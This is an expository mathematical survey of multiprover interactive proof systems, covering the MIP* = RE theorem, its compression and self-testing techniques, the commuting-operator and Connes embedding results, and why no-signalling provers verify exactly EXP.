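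Their proof builds this measurement from the ones the provers actually use. The provers give equal answers to equal questions, so each measurement barely disturbs the shared state, as in the argument of Kempe and colleagues. Consider a prover that measures as if asked about one random point on a line along the first coordinate, then as if asked about another. It draws the straight-line graph through the two outcomes. Because the provers pass the second test, the graph's value at a third point nearly always equals the answer another prover would give there. The combined measurement produces a whole linear function and no longer depends on the first coordinate of the question. The next step removes the second coordinate in a similar way, and after *n* steps the measurement does not depend on the question at all.

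Without correction, the error would grow exponentially with the number of steps. Babai and colleagues kept errors small by relying on the fact that a fixed table either agrees with a given function at a point or does not. This argument fails for quantum measurements, because two of them can differ slightly at every point, for example by a small rotation. Ito and Vidick improve the measurement at each step by solving a convex optimisation problem. Their loss depends on the number of coordinates, whereas the loss in the bound of Kempe and colleagues depends on the number of questions. With 100 coordinates and 10,000 possible values for each, there are 10<sup>400</sup> questions but only 100 steps.

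The full proof uses the problem of three-colouring an exponentially large graph. One prover runs a version of the sum-check, and the other two each supply one value from the table. The verifier assigns these roles at random and sometimes runs the multilinearity test instead. If the provers nearly always pass, replacing the two who look up values with classical provers barely changes their chance of passing. Only the remaining prover could then still use entanglement after seeing its question, and entanglement doesn't help a prover whose partners are classical. The classical analysis therefore applies to all three.

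It follows that MIP\* contains NEXP. Three entangled provers can pass one run of the protocol for a false claim with probability slightly below 1, and repeating the protocol in sequence makes this probability exponentially small. Honest provers need no entanglement, and Ito and Vidick note that proofs with this property can check exactly the problems in NEXP, because each is also valid with classical provers.

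### Two provers and low-degree tests

Ito and Vidick needed three provers and many rounds, or four provers and one round. Their questions were too long to give NP-hardness for games written out in full. A multilinear table for *N* variables needs a coordinate for each bit of a variable's name, so writing out the game takes more than polynomially many entries. A higher-degree polynomial can store the same table with fewer coordinates, which allows shorter questions.

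Vidick (2013), in *Three-player entangled XOR games are NP-hard to approximate*, therefore studied a test that Raz and Safra introduced for such polynomials in 1997. The verifier picks a random plane in the space of points and a random point on that plane. One player receives the plane and returns a low-degree polynomial on it, and another receives the point and returns a number. They pass if the polynomial equals that number at the point. The player with the plane does not know which point the verifier chose, so its polynomial has to match the other player's answers almost everywhere on the plane.

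Vidick's analysis follows the same outline as the multilinearity proof, going from lines to planes and then to larger spaces. He uses it to show that for three-player XOR games, unlike two-player ones, it is NP-hard to tell a classical value of at least 1 − ε from an entangled value of at most 1/2 + ε. In *Two-player entangled games are NP-hard* (2017), Natarajan and Vidick analyse the same test with two entangled provers and derive NP-hardness for two-player games whose answers are longer than one bit.

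These hardness results depend on the analysis of the low-degree test, but the theorem that MIP\* contains NEXP does not. Ji and colleagues later constructed games for the halting problem with two provers and one round. Every problem in NEXP reduces to the halting problem, so two entangled provers and one round are enough for NEXP too.

### Zero-knowledge proofs timed by the speed of light

Relativistic protocols use distance and timing to keep provers from communicating, as in the Bell tests. The verifier places a station next to each prover and requires replies before light could travel between the stations.

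The longer the messages in a relativistic proof, the farther apart the stations must be. Crépeau and colleagues consider an earlier relativistic proof that a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. For a graph with 500 vertices, a prover must send 250,000 commitments of a couple of hundred bits each. At a trillion bits per second, this takes about 50 microseconds, in which light travels 15 kilometres. Crépeau and colleagues estimate that the stations would have to be at least 100 kilometres apart.

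Their own protocol proves that a graph can be coloured with three colours, and each prover replies with two numbers from 0 to 2. The provers share a colouring and a random mask *b* for each vertex. The verifier sends each prover an edge and a random number for each end. The prover commits to the colour *c* of each end much as in the scheme of Ben-Or and colleagues, replying with *c* + *b* or *c* − *b* (mod 3) depending on the verifier's number. If the verifier asks both provers about the same vertex and receives both *c* + *b* and *c* − *b*, it can solve for *c*, so the provers reveal a colour by committing to it twice. When both receive the same edge, the verifier can check that its ends have different colours.

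Two provers are enough if they share only random numbers. Crépeau and colleagues handle entangled provers by adding a third, who receives the same question as one of the others and must give the same answer, and by applying the bound of Kempe and colleagues.

The protocol is still zero-knowledge with the third prover. To learn a vertex's colour, the verifier must ask two provers about edges that contain it. Learning the colours of two vertices that share no edge could reveal something about the colouring, but it would take four provers. With three, the verifier can at most learn the colours of a triangle, which are all different in any valid colouring.

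The guarantee against entangled provers is weak, however. Suppose each prover has 10,000 possible questions, and classical provers who lie fail at least once in 1,000 rounds. The bound then guarantees only that entangled provers fail about once in 10<sup>16</sup> rounds. At a million rounds per second, the verifier would need more than 300 years to expect one failure. Crépeau and colleagues were developing a physical implementation with a team that included physicists in Geneva. A practical guarantee against entangled provers would need a much better bound or a different protocol.

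## Why entangled provers can verify the halting problem

Ito and Vidick's protocol cannot take a verifier beyond NEXP, because its honest provers need no entanglement. Ji and colleagues proved that MIP\* = RE by using games that honest provers may need entanglement to win every time. Their efficient procedure turns any computer program into a game for two players, each of whom answers one question. The game's entangled value is 1 if the program eventually halts and at most 1/2 if it runs for ever.

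The length of the questions and answers grows polynomially with the length of the program's text, and so does the verifier's working time, regardless of how long the program runs. A program of a few lines may run for trillions of years before it stops, and the verifier could still check in a short conversation that it does.

One half of the theorem, that entangled provers cannot prove anything outside RE, is easy. A computer can search through strategies on larger and larger quantum systems and stop when it finds one that wins with probability above 1/2. The search stops if the claim is true and runs for ever if it is false, which is what RE requires. This works for any number of provers and rounds, even if the messages are quantum. The easy and hard halves together imply that two provers and one round can verify as much as any larger number of provers and rounds, which was previously an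 open question. The conversion turns the larger protocol into a search program and then turns that program into a two-prover, one-round game, in which the honest provers may have to work much harder than in the original protocol.

The hard half relies on a procedure called compression. It takes an infinite list of games, described by a short program that can produce any game on the list, and returns another infinite list. Game *n* on the new list corresponds to game 2<sup>*n*</sup> on the old one. If the old game has value 1, so does the new one, and if the old game has value at most 1/2, so does the new one. The verifier in the old game runs in time polynomial in 2<sup>*n*</sup>, so at *n* = 30 the questions and answers might be a billion bits long. The verifier in the new game runs in time only polynomial in *n*.

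### Forcing the provers to hold a known state

Compression makes the provers do most of the verifier's work, so the verifier uses self-tests to control what they do with their quantum systems. A game is a self-test for a particular state and set of measurements if every strategy that wins almost as often as possible uses nearly that state and those measurements. The provers may still choose different coordinates and hold extra systems that play no part in the game.

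The CHSH game is the simplest example, and the proof of Tsirelson's bound already contains most of the reason. In that proof, *S* reaches 2√2 only if *A*<sub>0</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>0</sub> stretches the shared state ψ by the full factor of 2. Both *A*<sub>0</sub>*A*<sub>1</sub>ψ and *A*<sub>1</sub>*A*<sub>0</sub>ψ have length 1, so their difference has length 2 only if they point in opposite directions:

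$$A_0A_1\psi=-A_1A_0\psi$$

The Pauli matrices *Z* and *X* have this property, and measuring them on a qubit is the same as measuring at 0° and 45°. Conversely, any two matrices that square to the identity and whose product changes sign when their order is swapped are *Z* and *X* in suitable coordinates, acting on one qubit of a possibly larger system. Alice and Bob must therefore each hold a qubit. To win as often as possible, they must also share the entangled state from the CHSH strategy on these two qubits.

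For the halting problem, honest players must be able to win every time, but the best entangled players win the CHSH game only 85.4% of the time. Ji and colleagues therefore use the magic square game, which entangled players can always win, to check that the product of two measurement operators changes sign when their order is reversed.

Compression needs a test for exponentially many entangled pairs, too many for the verifier to test one by one. Natarajan and Vidick found a more efficient test in 2018. The players measure all their pairs at 0° or all of them at 45°, and encode the string of outcomes as a low-degree polynomial. The verifier asks only for the polynomial's values at random points and applies the low-degree test. For *n* pairs, the questions need about log *n* bits, so a verifier with polynomially long questions can check exponentially many pairs.

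### Provers who draw their own questions

Natarajan and Wright (2019), in *NEEXP ⊆ MIP\**, used self-tests to show that entangled provers can prove more than classical provers can. NEEXP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in doubly exponential time, and it is strictly larger than NEXP. Scaling up a classical two-prover proof to NEEXP makes the questions exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier cannot write them down. In Natarajan and Wright's protocol, the provers sample these questions themselves by measuring their entangled pairs, a technique they call introspection.

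The difficulty is that each player must learn only its own question. Suppose the original verifier would send Bob a random point in a grid and Alice the row that contains it. If Alice also knew the column, she could give a polynomial that matches Bob's answer at that point and is wrong everywhere else.

The players can draw such a pair of questions from shared pairs of qubits, with one group of pairs for the digits of the row and another for the digits of the column. Bob measures all his qubits at 0° and reads off the point. Alice measures her row qubits at 0° and her column qubits at 45°. Outcomes at equal angles always match, while outcomes at angles 45° apart match only half the time. Alice therefore gets Bob's row exactly but learns nothing about his column from her other outcomes. She can't learn it later either, because measuring a qubit at 45° destroys the information that a measurement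 at 0° would have given.

For slanted lines, Alice makes the corresponding measurement along the line's direction. This direction is random and comes from additional pairs. Alice measures her halves of these pairs at 0°, and Bob measures his at 45° so that he does not learn the direction.

Dishonest players would try to learn more than their own questions, so the verifier has to check that they don't. A measurement compatible with both the 0° and the 45° measurements on a set of pairs cannot reveal anything about those pairs. Natarajan and Wright used this fact to build a test that checks that a player leaves certain pairs alone. With a refinement for partial information, such as Alice's knowledge of the row, the verifier can be confident that the players draw their questions with the right probabilities and learn nothing more.

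A second step shortened the answers and gave Natarajan and Wright a proof system for NEEXP with two provers, one round, and values of 1 for true claims and at most 1/2 for false ones. This was the first proof that entangled provers can verify more than classical ones while keeping a constant gap between the values of true and false claims. Earlier protocols for NEEXP and larger classes had gaps that shrank exponentially or faster as the input grew. William Slofstra had shown that no program can decide whether entangled players can win a given game with probability exactly 1, but it was still open whether a program could approximate a game's value.

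### Shortening the answers

When the players draw their own questions, the verifier's questions become short, but the players' answers are still exponentially long. The verifier therefore asks the players to prove that it would have accepted their answers. They write a probabilistically checkable proof, which is redundant enough that the verifier can check it by reading a few short, randomly chosen entries. The verifier's work is then polynomial in *n*.

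To write this proof, a player needs both questions and both answers, but each player has only one question and one answer. The standard solution for classical players is to have one player receive both questions and give both answers, while the other receives only one of the questions and must answer it the same way.

If the players are entangled, giving one player both questions can make an honest strategy impossible. In the CHSH game, that player might have to measure the same qubit at 0° and at 22.5°, and the first measurement would disturb the result of the second. Ji and colleagues therefore require that, in an honest strategy, the measurements for any two questions the verifier may ask together commute. The magic square game satisfies this condition when the verifier asks one player for a line and the other for a cell in that line. Measurements for questions the verifier never asks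 together need not commute, so entanglement can still help the players.

These two steps weaken the test. If the original game has value at most 1/2, the shortened game's value may be close to 1, though still below it by a constant. Ji and colleagues bring the value back down to at most 1/2 by asking the questions from many copies of a slightly modified game at once. The table follows game number *N* = 2<sup>*n*</sup> on the original list through the three steps.

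| Stage | Length of the questions | Time to judge the answers | Value for a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | polynomial in *N* | polynomial in *N* | at most 1/2 |
| Players draw the questions | polynomial in *n* | polynomial in *N* | below 1 |
| Players prove that their answers are good | polynomial in *n* | polynomial in *n* | below 1 by a constant |
| Verifier asks many copies at once | polynomial in *n* | polynomial in *n* | at most 1/2 |

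Natarajan and Wright could apply their method only once because it worked for one particular distribution of questions, such as a random plane and a random point on it. The questions in the shortened game had a more complicated distribution, which the players could not sample in the same way.

Ji and colleagues solved this by finding a class of distributions that compression preserves. In this class, each player's question is computed from a shared random string by a fixed rule for that player. The rule has at most nine stages, each of which reads a new part of the string and applies a linear function to it. The choice of function may depend on the results of earlier stages. In the example with points and lines, the string contains a point and a direction, and Bob's rule keeps only the point. Alice's rule reads the direction first, then applies to the point a linear function that gives the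 same result everywhere on a line in that direction. Players can draw questions from any distribution in this class, and the questions that check whether they did so honestly also follow a distribution in the class. Ji and colleagues designed a new probabilistically checkable proof so that the answer-shortening step would preserve the class too.

### The game that contains itself

Because the output of compression is a list of the right kind, a verifier can compress it again, as often as it likes. Ji and colleagues use this to build, for any program *M*, a list of games that refers to itself. In game *n*, the verifier follows this rule:

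1. Run *M* for *n* steps. If it halts, the players win whatever they answer.
2. Otherwise, compress the list that this game belongs to, and play game *n* of the compressed list.

The rule needs its own complete text to compress the list. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a program can always obtain its own text, so the definition is not circular.

Suppose *M* halts after 1,000 steps. In game 1, the verifier runs *M* for one step, sees that it has not halted, and plays a compressed version of game 2. Game 2 is a compressed version of game 4, game 4 of game 16, and game 16 of game 65,536. In game 65,536 the verifier would see *M* halt, so the players would always win and the game has value 1. Compression preserves this value at each step, so game 1 also has value 1. The verifier plays only game 1 and runs *M* for only one step.

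If *M* never halts, the chain has no end. Each game has value at most 1/2 if the next one does, but that alone doesn't bound the value of any game. Ji and colleagues get a bound from the amount of entanglement the players need. To win compressed game *n* with probability at least 1/2, players must pass the self-test, which requires at least exponentially many qubits, and they need at least as much entanglement as game 2<sup>*n*</sup> requires. Game 1 therefore requires at least as much entanglement as every later game in the chain. These amounts grow without limit, so no finite system is enough. The entangled value is the best winning probability that players with finite systems can approach, so it is at most 1/2.

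Lin's *MIPco = coRE* (2025) gives a different argument that does not depend on the amount of entanglement. After running *M*, the verifier also spends *n* steps searching for a strategy that wins game 1 with probability above 1/2, and if it finds one, the players lose whatever they answer. Suppose *M* never halts and the search succeeds. Then some later game in the chain is impossible to win, and by compression the value of game 1 is at most 1/2. This contradicts the verifier having found a better strategy. So if *M* never halts, the search never succeeds, which means that the value of game 1 is at most 1/2.

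### Provers whose measurements only commute

Lin's argument also works for commuting-operator provers, with the outcomes reversed. In game *n*, the verifier runs *M* for *n* steps, and the players lose if it halts. Otherwise, the verifier runs the NPA hierarchy on game 1 for *n* steps, and the players win if the hierarchy shows that game 1 has a commuting value below 1. If neither happens, they play the compressed game. If *M* halts, the players lose some game in the sequence, so compression makes the value of game 1 less than 1. If *M* never halts, the hierarchy can never show that the value of game 1 is below 1. If it did, the players would win some game in the sequence, and compression would give game 1 a value of 1, which is a contradiction. Since the hierarchy's bounds converge to the commuting value, game 1 must have value 1.

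Commuting-operator provers can therefore convince a verifier that a program runs for ever, and entangled provers can convince it that a program halts, but neither kind can do both. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and halt if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unresolved, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is false, entangled provers could convince the verifier of that, and if it is true, commuting-operator provers could.

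Lin's main technical task was to show that compression preserves the commuting value as well as the entangled one. Many steps in the earlier proof used finite matrices, and a commuting-operator strategy may have no finite approximation. Lin had already identified a class of infinite-dimensional strategies that behave like finite matrices in the relevant ways and come arbitrarily close to every commuting-operator behaviour. With these strategies, the original compression steps work with some changes, including a new proof that asking many copies at once is effective against commuting-operator players.

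The argument applies beyond games. Lin calls a problem compressible if a single procedure can shorten any list of its instances without changing the answers. The procedure takes a program that writes the *n*th instance in time polynomial in *n*, and returns a program that writes an instance with the same answer in time polynomial in log *n*. The halting problem is compressible, even though the new program has no time to write the original instance, let alone work out its answer. It instead writes a short program that works out the *n*th program on the original list and runs it. This short program halts exactly when the *n*th program does, and takes only about log *n* symbols to write. Lin proved that a problem in RE is compressible exactly when it is as hard as any problem in RE, and that the same holds for coRE.

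For entangled players, deciding whether a game's value is exactly 1 is harder than deciding whether a program halts. It is as hard as deciding whether a program halts on every input, a problem that is in neither RE nor coRE. For commuting-operator players, the exact version is no harder than the version with a gap, and both are coRE-complete.

Lin's paper passed peer review at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, which lists it among its accepted papers for 2026. CWI's *Best Student Paper Award for Breakthrough in Quantum Complexity* reports that it won the conference's prize for the best student paper. Lin also received a doctorate in September 2026 for a thesis on the same theorem. Conference reviewers often have only a few months, and the paper runs to more than 160 pages, so the conference review gives weaker assurance than a full journal review would. Ji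 and colleagues' proof has had closer scrutiny. They thank reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* for many corrections, and they have used language models to formalise the main theorem in Lean, with small departures from the written proof.

### Tsirelson's problem and Connes' embedding problem

Tsirelson's problem is whether entangled strategies, including their limits, can produce every commuting-operator behaviour. Tsirelson at first claimed that they can, but other researchers pointed out that this was not obvious. MIP\* = RE implies that they cannot, because the entangled and commuting values of some games must differ.

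Ji and colleagues also use the NPA hierarchy to construct a specific game whose entangled and commuting-operator values differ. Their program runs the hierarchy on the game built from the program itself, and halts if it finds that the commuting-operator value is below 1. If the program halted, the entangled value would be 1 and the commuting-operator value below 1, which is impossible because commuting-operator players can do everything that entangled players can. So the program never halts, which means that the entangled value is at most 1/2 and the commuting-operator value is 1.

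A negative answer to Tsirelson's problem also settles a question that Alain Connes raised in 1976 about certain infinite-dimensional algebras with a trace, a function that generalises the average of a matrix's diagonal entries. As Goldbring explains, the question is whether finite matrices can reproduce any finite amount of information about such an algebra to any accuracy. Connes remarked in passing that they "ought to". Work by Kirchberg, Fritz, Junge and others had shown that if Connes was right, the entangled and commuting-operator sets would have the same limits. The limits differ, so some of these algebras cannot be approximated this way.

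The proof did not produce an explicit algebra of this kind, because Ji and colleagues do not describe the commuting-operator strategy that wins their game. It also left open whether a counterexample could come from a group, a structure that mathematicians use to describe symmetries. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ji and colleagues report that automated methods have since shown that there is a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate, a related but possibly weaker result. They also mention further concrete counterexamples from very recent, heavily AI-assisted work.

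### What the provers would need

For a program that halts, the honest players can win with a finite amount of entanglement, but no computable formula gives that amount in advance. If one did, a computer could search all strategies up to that size to decide whether any given program halts. For every *n*, Ji and colleagues construct a game from the shortest program that halts after exactly *n* steps. Players can win it every time, but to win with probability above 1/2 they need a number of entangled pairs that grows at least in proportion to *n*. Since a short program can run for an enormous number of steps before halting, a game with short questions can require a correspondingly enormous quantum system.

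The provers also have to know that the program halts, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power. Real provers would have to run the program or find some other proof that it halts, so the protocol gives them no new way to solve the halting problem. Its benefit is that the verifier doesn't have to repeat their work.

The verifier also cannot learn that a program runs forever by watching the provers lose. They may lose because the program never halts, because it halts after more steps than they had time to run, or because they have too little entanglement. Waiting longer or using larger provers never rules out the last two explanations, so the theorem does not describe a physical device that decides halting.

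Real entanglement is also noisy, whereas the theorem requires that the players can share states as close to perfect as they like. Qin and Yao showed that a fixed amount of noise in every pair makes the value of a game computable. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2025) went further in *The Computational Advantage of MIP\* Vanishes in the Presence of Noise*, proving that noise removes the advantage entanglement gives a verifier in the proof systems they study.

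## Why no-signalling provers verify exactly EXP

The proof that MIP\* = RE controls entangled provers through the limits that quantum theory places on their measurements. No-signalling provers are not bound by those limits, but a verifier facing them can still check every problem in EXP, and no problem outside it. A puzzle about a triangle shows much of the reason why.

### Colouring a triangle with two colours

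Two players claim they can colour the vertices of a triangle red and blue so that neighbours always differ. This is impossible, because two of the three vertices must share a colour. Cleve and colleagues describe the odd-cycle game, which tests such claims on any cycle with an odd number *n* of vertices. Half the time the verifier sends both players the same vertex, and they must name the same colour. Otherwise it sends Alice a vertex and Bob the next one round the cycle, and they must name different colours. A triangle with vertices 0, 1 and 2 gives six equally likely question pairs.

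Classical players answer from fixed lists, and lists that won on all six pairs would give a proper colouring, which is impossible with two colours. If both players colour vertices 0 and 2 red and vertex 1 blue, they lose only when Alice receives 2 and Bob receives 0. Their best winning probability is therefore 5/6, or about 0.833.

Entangled players can use the same two-qubit state as in the CHSH game. Alice measures at −15°, 45° or 105° for vertices 0, 1 and 2, and Bob at 0°, 60° or 120°. If they receive the same vertex, their angles differ by 15° and they agree with probability cos²(15°). If they receive neighbours, the angles differ by 75° or 105°, and they disagree with the same probability. They therefore win on every question pair with probability

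$$\cos^2(\pi/12)=\frac{2+\sqrt3}{4}\approx 0.933$$

Cleve and colleagues prove that no quantum strategy does better. (Their printed formula for Alice's angles adds the 15° shift instead of subtracting it. With that sign, the players would win only half the rounds with neighbouring vertices.)

No-signalling players win every time with the coin-tossing strategy that defeats the test with two camps. For a cycle of *n* vertices, Botteron lists the three values as 1 − 1/(2*n*), cos²(π/(4*n*)) and 1, which match the triangle's values when *n* = 3.

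In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game*, Drmota, Main and colleagues (2024) played the game with two entangled strontium ions about two metres apart. Over 101,000 rounds on cycles of 3 to 27 vertices, the ions averaged 97.8% of the quantum limit. They beat the classical limit by about 26 standard errors on the triangle, and also beat it on cycles of up to 19 vertices. On longer cycles, the classical limit is too close to 1 for an imperfect device to exceed.

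### Why the test for NEXP fails

Whichever pair of vertices is chosen, the no-signalling players colour it properly. Their colourings of different pairs are consistent because each vertex is red half the time in every pair that contains it. But no random choice of a two-colouring for the whole triangle could produce these colourings on all three pairs, because every two-colouring gives two neighbours the same colour.

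Colourings of the whole triangle can produce all three pairs only if some have negative probabilities. One solution gives weight 1/4 to each of the six colourings that use both colours and −1/4 to each of the two that use only one. For any two vertices, the colourings where they differ have total weight 1, and those where they match have total weight 0. These weights form a quasi-distribution, meaning that they add up to 1 but can be negative. Chiesa, Manohar and Shinkar proved a related result about a standard test that checks whether a table of values follows a linear function. Any no-signalling strategy that passes this test with high probability is close to a quasi-distribution over linear functions.

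Babai and colleagues' protocol for NEXP compares the provers' answers to check that they come from a fixed table, but no-signalling provers can pass such comparisons without having a table. Suppose they claim that an exponentially large graph can be coloured with three colours. The verifier picks a random edge and asks each prover for the colour of one end, sometimes the same end for both. The provers give the same random colour if they are asked about the same vertex and two different random colours otherwise. Each prover's answer is equally likely to be any of the three colours, whatever the other is asked, so the strategy is no-signalling. It passes on every graph, including those that can't be coloured with three colours.

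A better test is unlikely to solve the problem in general. Ito notes that a proof system for NEXP that is sound against every no-signalling strategy would imply that EXP equals NEXP, which most researchers doubt.

### The upper bound

The EXP upper bound follows from the linear program for the no-signalling value. Suppose there are *k* provers and each question and answer has ℓ bits. The provers' table of answer probabilities then has 2<sup>2*k*ℓ</sup> entries, and the program needs a set of linear conditions for each of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> groups of provers. With a polynomial-time verifier, *k* and ℓ are polynomial in the input length, so the program is exponentially large and takes at most exponential time to solve. Ito credits this observation to Daniel Preda.

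The EXP upper bound holds however close the values for true and false claims are, because a computer can solve the linear program exactly. It does this without guessing, whereas in the proof that ordinary provers cannot go beyond NEXP, it has to guess the provers' table of answers.

### Starting from a known value

To show that a verifier can check everything in EXP, researchers use the fact that a deterministic computation starts from known values and that each step determines the next. The triangle shows why this helps. Suppose the verifier adds the rule that vertex 0 must be red. Players who never lost would have to satisfy this chain of requirements:

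- Alice says red for vertex 0, so Bob says blue for vertex 1.
- Alice therefore says blue for vertex 1, and Bob says red for vertex 2.
- Alice therefore says red for vertex 2, and Bob says blue for vertex 0, which breaks the new rule.

Every step relies on the no-signalling condition. Bob's chance of saying blue for vertex 1 is the same whether Alice receives vertex 0 or vertex 1, so what the verifier learns from one question pair carries over to the next. The coin-tossing strategy fails because the colour of vertex 0 is no longer random.

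Ito, Kobayashi and Watrous (2010), in *Quantum interactive proofs with weak error bounds*, apply this idea to computation. An exponentially long deterministic computation corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many gates, which a short program can describe one at a time. Each gate is a constant 0 or 1, or combines the values of one or two earlier gates. The provers claim that a particular gate has value 1. The verifier picks two gates at random, asks Alice for the inputs of one and asks Bob for the value of the other, then checks that:

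- if both received the same gate, Bob's value is what the gate produces from Alice's inputs;
- if Bob's gate is one of the inputs Alice reported, their values match;
- if Bob received the gate in the claim, he answered 1.

Honest provers compute every gate and always pass. If dishonest provers nearly always pass, Bob must nearly always be right about the constant gates, because the verifier knows their values. Suppose Bob is also nearly always right about gates 5 and 8, and gate 9 computes the AND of the two. When Alice receives gate 9, her values for gates 5 and 8 must match Bob's, so they are nearly always right too. Her answers have the same probabilities if Bob receives gate 9 instead, and his value must then be the AND of hers, so he is nearly always right about gate 9. The same argument applies to each later gate, so Bob must be nearly always right about every gate, including the one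 in the claim.

The errors that "nearly" allows can grow quickly. Bob's chance of being wrong about gate 9 can be as large as the sum of his chances of being wrong about gates 5 and 8, plus the chance of failing the checks. In Ito and colleagues' bound, the error triples from one gate to the next. If the circuit has *N* gates and the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/(*N*²3<sup>*N*</sup>). For only 20 gates, that is about one in 1.4 trillion. For a circuit with exponentially many gates, a verifier could not repeat the test often enough to rely on this bound.

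### How errors double, and how more provers stop them

This loss is a weakness of the test itself, not only of the proof. Ito and colleagues analyse a circuit with two gates in each row. The bottom two gates are constant 0s, and every higher gate computes the OR of the two gates in the row below, so every gate has value 0. The provers claim that a gate in the top row has value 1.

In their cheating strategy, each of the two gates in a row has value 1 with probability *p*, but Alice never reports both as 1. The OR of the two is therefore 1 with probability 2*p*, and each gate in the next row is 1 with that probability. Those two gates do the same calculation and should always be equal, but no check compares them. When Alice reports them as the inputs of a gate one row higher, she again reports at most one of them as 1, so the probability can double again. With 100 rows above the bottom one,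 an error with probability 2<sup>−100</sup> at the bottom becomes a certainty at the top, and the verifier rejects less than once in 10<sup>34</sup> rounds.

This strategy would fail if four provers had to report two neighbouring rows at once. Both gates in the upper row would have to equal the OR of the same two reported values, so the upper row could contain an error only if the lower row did. Under the no-signalling condition, a row's values have the same probabilities whether the provers report it with the row above or the row below. The chance that a row contains an error would then grow from one row to the next only by the chance of failing the checks, instead of doubling.

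In most computations a row is too long for a few provers to report in full. The protocol of Kalai, Raz and Rothblum therefore uses the low-degree encoding that Babai and colleagues used, which lets a modest number of random points stand in for a whole row. The verifier works from the known input to the output, checking that the points it reads are consistent with the computation's steps. If each of the *t* steps adds an error well below 1/*t*, the total error remains small.

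The full record of a deterministic *t*-step computation has length polynomial in *t*. According to *Toward Probabilistic Checking against Non-Signaling Strategies with Constant Locality* (Jahanara, Koroth and Shinkar, 2020), the verifier needs only poly(log *t*) random bits, questions and provers. If *t* is exponential in the input length, log *t* is polynomial in it, so a polynomial-time verifier can check every problem in EXP. Together with the linear program, this proves that the class is exactly EXP. The honest provers need no special correlations, since each can compute the record alone in time polynomial in *t*. Kalai and colleagues developed the protocol to turn it into a single-prover proof.

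Holden and Kalai describe a later paper by Kalai, Raz and Regev that uses this result to show that approximating a linear program's optimum is as hard as any polynomial-time problem, up to conversions that need little memory. This holds even if the set of allowed solutions is fixed in advance and an algorithm has unlimited time to process it.

### Why a guessed solution breaks the argument

The argument works only if each value in the computation follows from the ones before it. A NEXP computation starts with a proposed solution, such as a colouring, whose values the input does not determine, so there are no correct values to compare the provers' answers with.

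Suppose the provers claim to have coloured four vertices, each joined to the other three, with three colours. If the verifier requires vertex 0 to be red, the other three must be blue or green, and no two can match. This is the triangle puzzle again, and the provers can pass by tossing coins. With two colours, fixing the colour of one vertex in a connected graph fixes all the others, but with three colours there may be more choices to make.

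The verifier could also fix the colour of vertex 1, which would expose the cheating on this small graph. On larger graphs it might have to fix many more colours without knowing which are right. Trying every combination takes time exponential in the number of choices, and a NEXP problem can involve exponentially many choices. Provers who share only random numbers cannot cheat this way, because they must settle on one colouring before the questions arrive.

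### How the number of provers matters

Adding a third prover helps the verifier even when the solution is unknown. Suppose that in the triangle game, the verifier also sends Bob's question to a third player, Charlie, who must give the same answer as Bob. Suppose the players always win, and compare their answers with Bob's colour for vertex 0.

Suppose the players always win. Then Alice's colour for vertex 0 matches Bob's. Charlie's colour for vertex 1 differs from Alice's for vertex 0, so it differs from Bob's for vertex 0. Alice's colour for vertex 1 matches Charlie's, so it also differs from Bob's for vertex 0. Charlie's colour for vertex 2 differs from Alice's for vertex 1, so it matches Bob's for vertex 0, since there are only two colours. Alice's colour for vertex 2 matches Charlie's, so it also matches Bob's for vertex 0. But the verifier requires these two to differ. This chain uses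 each of the six question pairs once, so the chances of losing on them add up to at least 1, and the players lose at least 1/6 of the time.

This argument does not apply to two players because it compares Alice's and Charlie's answers with Bob's colour for vertex 0, which requires three answers at once. Toner (2009), in *Monogamy of nonlocal quantum correlations*, proved that an extended version of the odd-cycle game has the same classical, entangled and no-signalling value, 1 − 1/(2*n*).

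The probabilities of *k* no-signalling provers must be consistent for every set of up to *k* questions. Jahanara and colleagues call *k* the locality of the strategy. As *k* grows, the provers must satisfy more conditions, and if *k* equals the total number of questions, their strategy is a random choice among ordinary written proofs. The class of problems the verifier can check therefore depends on *k*, and also on the gap between the values for true and false claims.

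| Provers, one round each | Gap between true and false claims | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | constant | PSPACE |
| 2 | doubly exponentially small | EXP |
| up to about √(log *n*) | close to 1, with negligible error | PSPACE |
| 3 or another constant | constant | at least PSPACE, at most EXP |
| polynomially many | constant | EXP |

Two no-signalling provers with a constant gap verify exactly PSPACE in one round. The lower bound comes from a PSPACE protocol that Cai, Condon and Lipton designed for classical provers. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto proved that its error remains exponentially small against no-signalling provers. The upper bound comes from Ito's fast parallel algorithm for the linear program. The size of the gap matters, because the circuit test of Ito, Kobayashi and Watrous also uses two provers and one round but reaches EXP, with a gap too small to measure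 by repeating the test.

Holden and Kalai obtained their bound by converting a proof with *k* provers into one with two. The verifier sends one prover all *k* questions and the other a random selection of them, and requires their answers to match. To show that this conversion is sound, they take a two-prover strategy that passes with probability 1 − ε and build a *k*-prover strategy from it. The new strategy runs the two-prover strategy once for each of the 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible selections. If the verifier would accept every run, the *k* provers give the first prover's answers from a random run. Otherwise they refuse to answer, which happens with probability at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>ε. The answers to any group of questions match those of a second prover who saw only that group, so they reveal almost nothing about the other questions.

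The remaining step turns this strategy, which sometimes gives no answer, into a proper no-signalling one. Holden and Kalai could do this only with a large loss in success probability, which may fall to about 2<sup>−*dk*²</sup> for some constant *d*. If *k* is about √(log *n*), then 2<sup>*k*²</sup> is about *n*, so the gap shrinks only polynomially and Ito's algorithm can handle it in polynomial memory. With more provers, the algorithm needs more memory. The original proof must have a negligible error because the conversion can lose so much success probability.

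Their theorem therefore leaves open whether three provers could check all of EXP when the verifier accepts true claims with probability 2/3 and false ones with probability 1/3. If such a proof exists, no method could make its error negligible without adding provers, unless EXP equals PSPACE. Ito had already explained why his method does not extend to three provers. With two, he could distribute any leftover probability among further answer pairs, but with three, the leftover probabilities for every pair of provers must also come from a single joint distribution. Pairs can be consistent without having one, as in the triangle.

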